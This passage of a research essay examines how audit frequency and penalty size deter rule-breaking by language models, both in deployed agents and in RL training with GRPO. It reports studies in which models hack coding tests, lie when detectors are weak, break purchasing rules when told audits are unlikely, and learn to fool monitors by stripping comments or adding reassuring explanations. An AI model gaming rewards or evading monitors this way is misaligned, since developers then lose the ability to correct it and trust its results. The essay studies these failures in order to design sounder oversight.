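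Nobody appears to have tested schedules A, B and C on language models. A model that followed the last-outcome rule exactly, and always saw what would have happened after a violation, would be using the small-sample rule with a sample of one. The certainty of punishment would then matter even more for the model than it does for people.

The last-outcome rule doesn't fit every result. In the second task, GPT-4o mini's choices in the chat format matched the last-outcome player's only 56 percent of the time. They matched a rule of switching whenever the previous choice failed to pay 92 percent of the time. In that task, following this second rule means switching almost every round, so the model's figure of 49 percent is hardly evidence about rare events.

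The experiment is best treated as an early result. The models had to answer with a single letter, so unlike many current models, they couldn't write out a calculation first. Horowitz and Plonsky suggested that a system built to predict the next word may naturally neglect older text. This can't be the whole explanation, because later models built on the same principle have made much better use of long records.

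### Described odds and listed histories

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, each presented once as gains and once as losses. One pair was a 0.1 chance of losing 7 and a 0.2 chance of losing 4. Some prompts stated the outcomes and their odds. Others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random from the same odds. The researchers ran each prompt ten times, and the model chose once each time, without feedback.

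The researchers used as a benchmark a chooser who always takes the better average payoff. They scored each model by the correlation between its choice rates and the benchmark's across all the questions, with a maximum of 1. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem before answering, scored between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below 0.5. People scored 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the benchmark.

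Replacing the stated odds with a list of past outcomes moved all seven models away from the benchmark. The shift was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Ge and colleagues fitted a model of choice that includes a measure of how consistently someone picks the option they value more. For gambles involving gains, this measure fell from 221 to about 5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 181 to 11 for DeepSeek-Chat, but only from 1,000 to 460 for GPT-5.1.

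However, the gap doesn't appear to come from underweighting rare outcomes. In the same fitted model, a weighting value of 1 means that small probabilities get their correct weight, and a lower value means that they get too much. With listed histories, the three reasoning models had values of 0.99 or 1.00. Three of the four conversational models had values between 0.72 and 0.82, so if anything they overweighted small probabilities. The researchers advise caution about these estimates because different combinations of values can fit the choices almost equally well.

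Sampling error may also explain some of the gap. A list of 20 payoffs has a 12 percent chance of omitting an outcome whose probability is 0.1. Many models came closer to the benchmark with 100 payoffs than with 20, as we would expect if sampling error contributed to the gap.

The label "reasoning model" is a poor guide to how well a model reads a log of past outcomes. Among the smaller open models, even those trained for mathematical reasoning moved sharply away from the benchmark when they had to read outcomes from a list. No outcome in the experiment had a probability below 0.1, so good performance on these gambles doesn't show that a reasoning model would correctly weigh a 2 percent chance of losing 150.

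A card game is a closer test of the trade-off between certainty and severity of punishment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, had five models and 120 people draw repeatedly from four decks that gave gains and sometimes penalties. The two best decks had the same long-run return, but one had frequent small penalties and the other had rarer, larger ones. In the last ten rounds, people chose these two decks about equally often. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the deck with rarer penalties, as people would if the deterrence argument were right. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the deck with frequent small penalties.

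This fits the split that Ge and colleagues found, though five models are too few to show that reasoning caused the difference. Neither preference was a mistake, since the two decks paid the same in the long run.

### Newer models and the last outcome

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 100-round experiment with 2026 models. But *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested one part of it, whether a single recent outcome can outweigh a long record, on 11 current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

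The study used 256 invented workplace tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. A log gave each tool's success rate over at least 180 runs, which was 80 to 93 percent for the better tool and 50 to 70 percent for the worse one. The model then read that the better tool had just failed by chance, along with an irrelevant note, and had to choose a tool for the next run. It picked the worse tool 0.4 percent of the time, far less often than a model that relied on the last outcome would have.

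This test was easier than the one given to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, because the log already contained the counts and one tool was plainly better. The failures were also fairly common and caused the same loss with either tool, so the study doesn't cover rare, large losses.

The last outcome had more influence when models also read it as advice. Some agents write a lesson after each run and read it before later ones. When a model wrote a lesson from the chance failure and a fresh session of the same model read it alongside the log, that session picked the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, even though the lesson added no evidence to the log. The lesson raised this rate by about 4 percentage points in tasks where the log stated that failures were independent of one another, and by 18 points where it didn't. In exploratory comparisons, the effect was clear in six models, including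 Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, and small or undetectable in the five Claude and GPT models.

After a lucky success with the worse tool, the corresponding effect was close to zero, although Nakayashiki cautions that this doesn't rule out harm. If lessons about audits worked the same way, a note from a caught violation would make the agent more cautious, and an uncaught violation would add little encouragement. That would resemble the hot stove effect more than underweighting, but this is a guess because the study contained no violations.

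### An agent that knows the audit rate and penalty

An agent that knows q and P only has to multiply them and compare the result with the gain. The frontier reasoning models handled stated odds well, so they could probably do this for schedule A too, though that is an extrapolation and assumes they actually do the calculation. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models choose what to report under a stated audit policy. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each possible report, the models almost always chose the best one, whether that meant telling the truth or suppressing it. When the prompt described only the policy, they chose the truthful report much less often.

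A model may comply less when told that enforcement is weak than when told nothing about enforcement. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models buy office supplies under a rule that required buying from a certified vendor, which cost at least 2,400 dollars more than buying from the cheapest one. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the rule was phrased as a command and no penalty was mentioned. Its compliance fell to 34 percent when it was also told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was 2,400 dollars. It always complied again when an audit was likely and the fine was 7,200 dollars. Because the likelihood of an audit and the fine rose together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

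An audit that is sure to happen may still deter little cheating if the agent isn't told of any consequence. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution had to fail that test. Half of the prompts said that a human auditor would review every change. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97 percent of attempts without this notice and 75 percent with it. The notice hardly changed how often DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus cheated, and two Claude models never cheated with or without it. Across the five models, the effect of the notice wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

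### An agent that has only its own record

An agent can weigh every past outcome correctly and still act as if it underweighted the penalty, because its record may contain no penalty. An agent that perfectly averaged 20 past violations would violate 67 percent of the time under schedule A, as often as a person who recalls 20 violations.

Once a penalty of 150 enters a record of 20 violations, the average drops to −6.5 and the agent stops violating. If it can't see what later violations would have brought, the hot stove effect keeps it complying. The penalty might later drop out of the record, because a context has a limited length and agents often summarize their logs. An agent could then start violating again without having learned anything new. These are inferences from the arithmetic, since none of these experiments gave an agent a long record of its own audited violations.

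### An agent that has both

Knowing only the size of the penalty would already change the calculation. Suppose the agent knows that P is 150 but not what q is, and begins by treating every audit rate as equally likely. After n violations without an audit, its estimate of the audit rate is

1 / (n + 2).

The expected penalty stays at or above the gain of 1 until the agent has 149 unpunished violations on record. It would need 29 with schedule B's penalty and 5 with schedule C's. Under each schedule, the chance that a record of the required length contains no penalties is at most 5 percent. The three schedules deter this ideal reader almost equally, because it needs a longer clean record before it risks a larger penalty.

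If the agent also knows q, its own record should make no difference unless it doubts the description. People are influenced by their record even when they are told the odds. The evidence that models also depart from a description comes from single outcomes. When Okamoto and colleagues kept the stated enforcement weak but added news that another company had been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8 to 92 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12 to 80 percent. News that another company had escaped an audit significantly lowered compliance in only two of the 12 models.

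One reported fine therefore influenced the agents far more than the statement that audits were unlikely. But each agent chose right after reading the news, so the experiment did not test whether the fine would still deter an agent after 20 purchases without an audit.

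## Does the certainty rule carry over to sparse audits of AI training?

During training the developer's code determines how much a penalty counts, so we can check the training argument one step at a time:

1. A policy learns about the penalty only from rollouts that an auditor has checked.
2. Auditors check few of the rollouts that contain violations.
3. Training gives those few rollouts less weight than their penalties call for.
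4. So, at the same expected penalty, frequent small penalties deter the policy more than rare large ones.

The policy learns about the penalty only from audits, unless the developer also describes it in the instructions. An unaudited violation counts as a success. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checking program accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

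Auditors also check only a small share of violations, but that share can still be a large number. A training run with 600 steps and 512 responses per step contains about 307,000 responses, so auditing 2 percent of them means about 6,100 audits. A lack of evidence is mainly a problem in short runs or when the violation is rare.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that training underweights the audited rollouts, because this depends on the training method.

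### Which training methods underweight a rare penalty

The table applies the earlier calculations to an expected penalty larger than the gain.

| Training method | Effect on a rare, large penalty | Do frequent, small penalties deter more? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtracts the group mean only; small steps, many audits | Counts in full | No, the schedules tie |
| Subtracts the group mean only; few audits in the whole run | Often never occurs | Yes, in most runs |
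| Also divides by the standard deviation of a small group | Shrinks to the size of an ordinary reward | Yes |
| Clips rewards to a fixed range | Shrinks to the edge of the range | Yes |
| Clips gradients, or uses Adam | Shrinks if penalties are far enough apart | Sometimes |

When the schedules tie, Becker's conclusion holds, and the developer can save money by auditing rarely. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this tie. If the training program only subtracts the group mean from each reward, an audit scheme affects the expected gradient only through the product of each violation's chance of being audited and the change in its reward when caught.

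The rule can also reverse. Suppose the gain from a violation is 1 and the expected penalty is 0.8. If auditors catch every violation and deduct 0.8, a lone violator in a group of eight earns 0.2 more than the others, and group normalisation turns that lead into the full advantage of +2.65. If auditors instead catch 60 percent of violations and deduct 1.33, a caught violator earns less than the others, and the average advantage of violating is 2.65 × (0.4 − 0.6), or −0.53. The rarer, larger penalty deters the violation, even though violating still earns more reward on average.

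A railway can't change how its passengers remember inspections, whereas a developer can delete a division from the training code.

### Experiments that vary how much is detected

Several recent experiments have penalised language models for reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is measured. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. The model could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. The reward was 3 higher for a solution that passed than for one that failed, even if it passed by cheating. They used GRPO with group normalisation and ran every condition ten times.

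A monitor checked every rollout, and the program deducted between 1.5 and 6 from the reward of each one the monitor flagged. Hacking did not fall when the penalty was light or the monitor caught few hacks. The expected penalties were too small to deter even a risk-neutral policy, so underweighting isn't needed to explain this. At its strictest setting, one monitor caught 13 percent of hacks on test data. With the standard penalty of 3, a hack would lose about 0.4 on average, but it earned 3 more than failing.

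Another experiment, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), gave 1 point for a truthful answer, 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected one. An undetected lie earns 1 point more than the truth and detection takes away 3, so lying has a lower expected reward than telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. But policies trained with GRPO lied in most answers unless the detector caught about 70 percent of lies. They lied in 93 percent of answers when it caught 57 percent of lies, and in 8 percent when it caught 95 percent.

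The threshold is twice as high as the expected penalty implies, and higher than the break-even rate of one half for a lone violator under group normalisation. The most likely reason is that a detector tends to miss the same kinds of lie every time, whereas a random audit catches 57 percent of lies however the policy words them. A policy that tries many wordings can find the kinds of lie the detector misses and use only those, and Cundy and Gleave's dishonest policies did evade the detector almost every time.

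Their comparison with another training method supports this. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so the policy can't test its own lies against the detector. The policy's lying rate rose only gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates.

Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with simulated ones whose mistakes were random. Simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The detection rate alone is therefore a poor guide to a monitor's effect in training, and we can't use results from fallible detectors to work out how often to audit at random.

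Two experiments did use random audits. Li and colleagues used the same programming problems and started from a model that hacked in 24 percent of rollouts. They checked a random third of the solutions that passed the tests. When they caught a hack, they cut its reward from 3.5 to −2.5. Late in training, between 46 and 56 percent of rollouts were hacks.

The expected penalty again explains much of the result. The average hack still earned 3.5 − 0.33 × 6, or 1.52, while an honest failure earned 0.5. Honest attempts would have needed to succeed 34 percent of the time to earn as much on average. When Li and colleagues audited only a tenth of passing solutions, a heavier penalty suppressed hacking only temporarily.

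Random audits worked better in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which trained a very small model to rewrite sequences of digits. The training program corrected the updates using audits of all, half or a quarter of the accepted answers. Hacks became rarer and correct answers more common at all three rates. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers can therefore be enough, but the task was simple and training lasted only 20 rounds, so this result may not be typical.

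### Changing the audit rate at a constant expected fine

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests the certainty rule most directly. The study trained small language models to score well with a reward model, a program that predicts how good people would find a response. Two stronger reward models stood in for true quality. Unaudited responses kept the first model's score, while audited ones got the stronger models' score, minus a fine for any overrating by the first model beyond a tolerance.

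The audit rate times the fine was always 1, so auditing 2 percent of responses went with a fine of 50 per unit of excess overrating, and auditing 20 percent with a fine of 5. A separate language model judged the results. Rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits, and each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the trained model's win rate by 3.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.5.

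This is what the certainty rule predicts, and group normalisation can't be the cause, because the training method subtracted an average without dividing by the standard deviation. But frequent audits also gave the policy more accurate scores. If the first model overrates a response by r, the tolerance is t, the audit rate is p and the fine is F, the average deduction is

pr + pF × max(0, r − t).

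The second term is the fine, which stays the same as long as pF does. The first term comes from replacing the score, and it grows tenfold when the audit rate rises from 2 percent to 20 percent. For a response overrated by 2 with a tolerance of 1, the total rises from 1.04 to 1.40, so the more frequent audits were also about a third harsher. For overrating within the tolerance, where only the first term applies, they were ten times as harsh.

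The result is still the best available evidence that frequency matters in practice. At the 2 percent rate, a batch of 512 responses contained about ten audits and, at first, about one fine, so the policy did receive some penalties. Noise from the large fines may have hurt training, or the extra accurate scores may have helped the other policies.

### The experiment that is still missing

Nobody appears to have varied the audit rate while holding the expected penalty constant, both with and without group normalisation. The programming problems would suit this experiment because a full set of tests can identify every hack for measurement, while training uses only the audited results.

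The experiment could start from a model that already hacks in about a quarter of rollouts, as Li and colleagues' experiment did. Auditors would check a random 2, 10, 50 or 100 percent of hacks, with respective penalties of 150, 30, 6 and 3 times the reward for passing. Unaudited rollouts would keep their ordinary reward, so that more audits wouldn't also mean better scores. Adding an unaudited condition and running all five with normalisation on and off would make ten conditions. Ten runs of each would take 800 to 1,200 GPU-hours if each run took 8 to 12, as Wong and colleagues' did.

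If the earlier calculations are right, training without normalisation should end with similar amounts of hacking at all four audit rates, though individual runs should vary more at 2 percent. With normalisation on, auditing 2 or 10 percent should fail and auditing 100 percent should work. A 50 percent rate is borderline for groups with a single hack, so training at that rate should slow down as hacks become rare. If frequent audits were also clearly more effective without normalisation, the calculations would be incomplete.

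A gradient clipping cap that suits ordinary training could reduce the effect of the largest penalties, which would look like underweighting. The researchers should therefore raise the cap, or at least record how often it applies. Removing the division also changes the usual size of an update, so they should first match the learning speed of the two unaudited conditions. A few extra runs that vary the penalty while keeping the audit rate at 10 percent would show whether severity has a separate effect.

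### More frequent, cheaper checks

The simplest remedy is to replace a few careful reviews with many quick ones. Suppose an automatic scan costs a twenty-fifth as much as a review. The developer can then scan half of all rollouts on the budget for reviewing 2 percent of them. If the scan catches 60 percent of the violations in the rollouts it checks, the effective audit rate is 30 percent, and a penalty of 10 gives an expected penalty of 3.

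One drawback of the scan is that it can penalize honest rollouts by mistake. If it flags 5 percent of them, each honest rollout loses 0.25 on average. The rate can be much higher in practice. When Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold of one monitor, it caught 88 percent of hacks instead of 51 percent, but it flagged 40 percent of honest solutions instead of 10 percent. The scan will also miss the same violations every time, and the policy can learn to commit those.

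A quick scan that only withholds the reward may not deter violations at all. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the direction of learning depends on whether good answers are more likely than bad ones to earn the reward. If honest attempts succeed 20 percent of the time, auditors must catch more than 80 percent of violations for honest attempts to earn the reward more often. If honest attempts succeed half the time, that threshold falls to 50 percent.

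The same audits are therefore more effective on easier tasks. Wong and colleagues found that, without monitoring, all runs learned to hack on a hard problem set, of which the model could initially solve 20 percent, but only 60 percent of runs did on an easier set, of which it could initially solve 49 percent. The drawback of using easier tasks is that the model practises less on the hard problems the developer may care about most.

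### Keeping the penalty outside the normalisation

A developer who wants to keep group normalisation for the task reward can apply the penalty afterwards:

1. Compute each rollout's advantage from the task reward alone, ignoring audits.
2. Subtract a fixed amount w from the advantage of every caught violation.
3. Update the policy without normalising again.

A lone violator in a group of eight starts with an advantage of 2.65, so its average is now 2.65 − qw, and the size of the penalty matters again. Violation becomes less likely if w exceeds 132 at an audit rate of 2 percent, 26 at 10 percent or 5.3 at 50 percent. Subtracting w this way also helps when all eight rollouts violate, because the caught one gets −w and the other seven get no compensating boost.

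The drawback is noisier training. An advantage of −132 may dominate the batch or hit a gradient cap, and a mistaken audit penalizes honest work just as heavily. The developer also has to choose w by trial and error, because advantages no longer have the same scale as rewards.

### Auditing suspicious rollouts more often

Reviewers can catch more violations by concentrating on rollouts that look suspicious, but a uniform penalty would then fall mostly on violations of the suspicious-looking kind. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by dividing the penalty by the rollout's chance of an audit. If the penalty would be D with every rollout audited, and this rollout's chance is π, the program deducts D/π when a reviewer catches it. The average deduction is D, and the variance is

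D²(1 − π)/π.

Schedules A, B and C already fit this formula. Each is an inverse-weighted version of auditing everything with a penalty of 3.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 rollouts contains 100 violations and the developer can review only 50 rollouts. A quick screen flags 100 rollouts, of which 80 are violations; the other 20 violations are among the 900 unflagged rollouts. The developer can audit 5 percent of all rollouts, or 20 percent of the flagged ones and 1 in 30 of the rest.

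| | Uniform audits | Targeted audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for a caught violation, flagged | 60 | 15 |
| Penalty for a caught violation, unflagged | 60 | 90 |
| Average number of reviews | 50 | 50 |
| Average total penalty | 300 | 300 |
| Variance of the total | 17,100 | 8,100 |
| Standard deviation of the total | 131 | 90 |

Uniform audits would need 100 reviews to achieve the same variance, so targeting halves the number of reviews. Without the weights, a flat penalty of 15 would reduce the reward for an unflagged violation by 0.5 on average. This is less than the gain of 1, so training would favour violations that the screen misses.

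Almost two thirds of the remaining variance comes from the 20 unflagged violations, which are now penalized less often but more heavily. If the policy learned to commit only unflagged violations, the variance would rise to 26,100, higher than under uniform audits. Wang and colleagues found that random audits did as well per audit as targeted ones. They also found a small excess of responses just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit, which is a first sign of evasion. A rule that never audits below a threshold can't use inverse weighting, because no weight can make up for an audit probability of zero.

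Group normalisation undoes the inverse weighting by shrinking the penalty of 90 to the size of an ordinary reward. Li and colleagues calculated the average push towards hacking for a group with four hacks and four honest failures. It is 0.468 without audits and −0.468 with a full audit. When auditors check 28 percent of the hacks, inverse weighting before normalisation gives 0.016, almost no push either way.

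Applying the weight after normalisation solves this. The program audits a whole group, computes the normalised advantages with and without the audit results, and divides the difference by the probability of auditing that group. A lone violator's advantage is 2.65 before the audit and −2.65 after it. At an audit rate of 10 percent, the program adds −5.29/0.1, which brings the violator's advantage to about −50. The average over audited and unaudited groups is −2.65, the same as with a full audit, but the standard deviation is about 16.

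Li and colleagues measured the harm from that noise in a number puzzle that the model could cheat at by changing the target. Weighting the penalties before normalisation and weighting them after it both reduced hacking. But over three runs of each, the models ended 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new puzzles than models trained with the researchers' own method at the same budget. Models trained with a full audit came within about two points of that method's accuracy, so the loss seems to come from the randomness of the weighted penalties.

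Their method uses no weights. It audits whole groups, starting with those where the fewest attempts passed the tests, and gives caught hacks a moderate fixed penalty. Normalisation gives a lone passing attempt among sixteen an advantage of 3.75, but each of twelve passing attempts only 0.56, so catching a lone hack removes more encouragement to hack per review. On the programming problems, this method brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps and used about half as many reviews as random auditing. In a single run, giving caught hacks a reward of −0.25 suppressed hacking as well as −2.5 did. The method is less suitable when most of a group cheats, because it audits such groups last.

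### Replaying caught violations

A developer can also save the rollouts that auditors caught and replay them in later batches. Suppose each caught violation appears r times in total, each time as the only violation in a normalised group. Training then discourages violation if the audit rate is above 1/(1 + r), so r must be more than 49 at an audit rate of 2 percent, or more than nine at 10 percent. Replay spreads a large penalty over many updates, so normalisation can't cancel it all at once.

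But replay adds no new evidence. Forty-nine copies of one caught rollout may teach the model to avoid that particular text, and they also repeat any mistake the auditor made. The stored rollout comes from an older policy, so an accurate update must weight it by its current probability divided by its old one. For a long program, this ratio can become extremely small or large after a few updates. If training only subtracts the mean, replay is just another way to raise the penalty.

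### Treating an unaudited rollout as unknown

All these remedies still record an unaudited violation as a success. Another approach treats its true reward as unknown and estimates it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner sees the reward for only some of its attempts. As a simple test, it suggested showing the reward on a random 10 percent of attempts and checking whether the learner does nearly as well as when it sees every reward. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalised a version in which the reward is available in a few settings but the policy must also succeed in others.

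Language-model experiments have since come close to that goal. *TraPO* (2025) used correct answers for 10 percent of its problems to guide learning on the rest, for which it took the most common answer in a group as a provisional label. Its results were close to those of fully labelled training. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also used labels for 10 percent of problems and reported better results than fully labelled training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) instead selected the problems most worth labelling.

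These methods need some information about the unlabelled attempts. A majority vote can provide this in mathematics, where correct answers tend to agree, but if most attempts at a task game the tests, the vote doesn't show which attempts are honest.

Monitored Markov decision processes describe the missing rewards more formally. In a Markov decision process, an agent's action determines its reward and the situation it faces next. Parisi and colleagues, in *Beyond Optimism* (2024), studied a version in which a monitor may hide the reward from the agent, but the reward still counts. In one example, the agent can press a button to see its rewards but loses some reward for doing so. It should press the button until it learns where the reward is, then stop.

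Under this view, every violation lowers the reward by 3 and an audit only reveals the loss, so an unaudited violation is no evidence that violating is safe. When no amount of exploration can reveal an outcome, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has the agent assume the worst, so it avoids an unobservable path even if a treasure lies at the end. Such an agent would avoid any action that nobody ever audits, whether it is a violation or harmless. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) instead lets the agent learn a model of the reward and apply it where the reward is hidden.

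For audits, that means training a predictor of their results:

1. Auditors check a random sample of rollouts and label the violations.
2. A predictor learns to estimate the probability that a rollout is a violation.
3. The program deducts 3 times that probability from every rollout.
4. Auditors keep checking random rollouts, and the predictor trains on the new labels.

An accurate predictor turns schedule A's rare penalty of 150 into a small penalty on every violation. The predictor doesn't always have to be very accurate. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) trained a simulated robot arm with learned rewards and found that imperfect rewards could still produce useful policies. But the arm learned from recorded data, so unlike a language model that trains on its own attempts, it couldn't search for actions that the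 predictor overrated.

*hacktrace* (2026) gives an example of such a search. A simple predictor based on word frequencies initially separated cheating from honest solutions very well. With a penalty ten times the reward for passing, the model learned to write cheating solutions with almost no code comments. By step 240 the predictor ranked cheating solutions as less suspicious than honest ones, and 46 percent of passing rollouts were cheats. A severe penalty couldn't help once the predictor had stopped detecting the cheating. Training with a different predictor, based on the model's behaviour, brought cheating to zero in a longer run with a penalty equal to the reward, but did much worse with half that penalty.

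Wong and colleagues saw similar evasion. When a language model acted as judge, 29 percent of cheating solutions included a reassuring explanation after the code, up from 5 percent without the judge. The accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in the training, also fell by 30 to 34 percentage points on these solutions. Replacing the predictor may therefore not restore detection, and the developer needs random audits by a stronger method to notice the problem.

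They also tried dropping flagged rollouts from training without penalising them. With monitors that read the model's internal activity, this stopped the model from learning to disguise that activity, though it could still find hacks that the monitor missed. Even with a perfect monitor, this approach failed in four of ten runs, because the model kept learning from solutions that overwrote the tests but didn't count as full hacks. Dropping a rollout removes its reward but gives the model no reason to avoid what it did.

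### Telling the model about the audits

Finally, the developer can state the rule in the instructions during training. If the model complies from the start, it commits few violations, so training has fewer unaudited successes to reinforce. Stating the rule takes almost no effort, but it doesn't change the reward. Violations that escape an audit still receive more reward than compliance, and under group normalisation they can gradually reduce the model's initial compliance.

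Stating the audit rate along with the prohibition also risks teaching the policy to comply only when the stated rate is high. Some models already comply less when told that enforcement is weak. A plain prohibition doesn't give the policy that cue. None of these training experiments appears to have varied what the model knew about the audits, so it is unclear how long the effect of either kind of statement would last.
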